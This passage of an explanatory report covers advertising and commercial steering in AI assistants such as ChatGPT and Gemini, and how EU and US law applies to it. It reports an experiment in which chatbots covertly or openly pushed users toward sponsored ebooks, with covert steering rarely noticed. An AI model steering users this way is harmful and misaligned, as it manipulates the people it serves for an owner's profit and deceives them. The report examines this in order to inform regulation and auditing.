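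*OpenAI is putting ads inside ChatGPT's image generation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's advertising reached 31 European countries in late August and passed $1 billion in annualised revenue in under 200 days. OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. It also has a system that judges whether a conversation is emotionally vulnerable or sensitive before an ad appears. Used as described, this system protects users, but a less scrupulous owner could use it to find the moments when users are easiest to persuade.

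Google has tested ads in AI Mode. *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026) covers a count of the ads already appearing in Google's AI answers and in ChatGPT. *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind is hiring an engineering director to build ads for the Gemini app. The listing describes using several messages from a chat to match people with ads.

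An owner can also earn money from the sale itself. When OpenAI launched checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it said that merchants would pay a small fee on each purchase and that the fee would not affect product results. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they offered that checkout. The convenience of buying in the chat was a good reason to do this, but OpenAI also earned a fee from those purchases.

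Qiu and Mei found no public documentation of a system that auctions space inside the text of an answer. This is reassuring about advertising as companies describe it, but it doesn't rule out an assistant favouring its owner's other products, which requires no advertiser or auction.

### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate people. Platforms must also state the main criteria they use to rank content, and the largest platforms and search engines must offer a version of their recommendations that doesn't use profiling. Fines can reach 6 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

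ChatGPT doesn't fit neatly into these rules. In August 2026, the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine, a class that previously contained only Google Search and Bing (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). Constantin reports that the Commission avoided calling it a platform because that might have shielded OpenAI from liability for what ChatGPT writes.

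The EU Digital Services Act's ban on manipulative design applies only to online platforms, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. Its ban on targeting ads with sensitive personal data has the same limit, so ChatGPT seems to fall outside both. It is still subject to older consumer law, which requires traders to disclose when someone has paid for a higher place in search results.

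From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess the risks that ChatGPT poses to elections, fundamental rights and users' wellbeing, and take steps to reduce them. It must also publish a year's worth of ads, with the advertiser, targeting criteria and reach of each. An outsider could use this record to see who paid to reach people asking about debt, for example, but not whether an answer described a competitor unfairly.

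Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, and that it isn't clear how far the duties extend to ordinary chat. They also expect the designation to give independent researchers access to data, which may matter more than the ad record. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right of access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take visitors away from news sites.

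The rule on profiling is hard to apply to an assistant's written answers. A video service can avoid profiling by showing videos in date order. An assistant could ignore its memories of a person, but it would still have to use what they had just typed, which might include their income or illness.

The Commission has enforced the design rule at least once. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million, partly because the platform sold blue check marks that misled people about which accounts it had verified. Two months earlier, an Amsterdam court had ordered Meta to make Facebook and Instagram remember when users chose a feed without profiling, after a digital rights group complained that the apps kept switching back to the profiled one. Both cases involved features that anyone could inspect, so they don't show how a regulator would prove that an assistant had steered one person towards a particular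 hotel.

### The AI Act and the Digital Fairness Act

The EU's AI Act applies to chatbots and generated screens however the DSA classifies them. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, to distort their behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

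The requirement of significant harm excludes most of what this section describes. Choosing a sponsored ebook causes no significant harm, and overpaying by $30 for a hotel room probably doesn't either, even if millions of people do it. Under the law's preamble, ordinary, lawful advertising is also not in itself manipulative. The ban doesn't seem to have led to any public fines so far.

The Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act would close some of these gaps. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the draft of 11 November 2026 would extend the ban on manipulative design to every trader with an online interface. It would also cover designs likely to distort people's economic behaviour, without requiring significant harm. The Commission could add new patterns to a blacklist and, in large cross-border cases, could itself impose fines of up to 6 per cent of turnover.

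The law is still only a proposal. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply from a year after the law entered into force. The Commission's own impact assessment had preferred a ban on personalised ads that exploit people's vulnerabilities in general, but the draft leaves it out.

*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect people who use AI agents. A blacklist works well for tricks that look the same every time, such as a false claim that a product has almost sold out. It would work less well for a model that writes a new sales pitch for each person, so regulators would probably have to rely on the general ban.

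### American law

The United States has no general federal ban on manipulative design. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and a 2010 law requires companies that sell subscriptions online to explain the terms, get informed consent and provide a simple way to cancel.

The FTC used these powers against Amazon, which it accused of signing people up for Prime subscriptions without their consent and making it hard to cancel. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing.

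That case was about defaults and hiding on screens that millions of people saw. It could also count as deceptive if a company secretly took money for its assistant's recommendation. But if the assistant labelled the recommendation as sponsored, made no false statements and merely described the competitors without enthusiasm, the FTC would have a much harder case. The labelled chatbot in the ebook experiment did something close to this, and most people still chose a sponsored book.

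### Do competition and reputation restrain owners?

Owners have their own reasons not to steer people too hard. An assistant depends on trust, and someone who feels cheated can switch to another one in minutes. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads, which suggests that at least one company sees restraint as a selling point. The other assistants label ads and show them in separate spaces, as we would expect if their owners worry about their reputations.

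Reputation restrains an owner only if steering would probably cost more than it earned:

- chance of exposure × loss if exposed > gain from steering

If steering users earns the owner $1 million and exposure would cost $5 million, the owner profits on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 20 per cent.

The ebook experiment provides some support for this argument. When the chatbot persuaded openly, 22 per cent of people noticed some bias, and 80 per cent of the books they then named were sponsored. With a million users, that would mean over 200,000 suspicious people, some of whom would complain in public. People also minded when they found out. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot, compared with 1 point in the search group.

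However, about six in seven people who had kept their book still kept it after learning the truth. They also learned it from researchers who had the instructions and the list of sponsored books. Real users would only suspect it, and if each of them saw different recommendations, the company could answer any complaint by saying that the recommendations were personalized.

Owners who want to protect their reputation may also steer people more subtly instead of being honest with them, because subtle steering can work without causing a backlash. When the chatbot hid its intentions, 41 per cent of people still chose a sponsored book, about twice the rate expected by chance, and only 15 per cent noticed any bias. Luguri and Strahilevitz similarly found that people resented the aggressive designs but not the subtle ones.

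Competition hasn't removed dark patterns from other software. *The Siren Song of LLMs* cites a study that found dark patterns in 95 per cent of popular mobile apps, and an average of seven per app, although most apps have plenty of rivals. People can't choose the less deceptive app if they can't tell which one it is. In the ebook experiment, people reported more satisfaction with every version of the chatbot than with the search page, including the versions that worked against their interests.

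Companies' promises can change, too. According to *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, some companies now experimenting with sponsored content had earlier called advertising in chat "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". ChatGPT subscribers can avoid the ads by paying for a more expensive plan, so competition for customers protects them better than it protects free users.

Competition and reputation probably keep the large assistants from using the crude persuasion seen in the experiments. These pressures would work better against subtle steering if outsiders could test for it, for example by comparing an assistant's answers with and without its commercial instructions. Companies could let auditors do this now, and a company that keeps advertising out of its assistant's answers would have little to lose.
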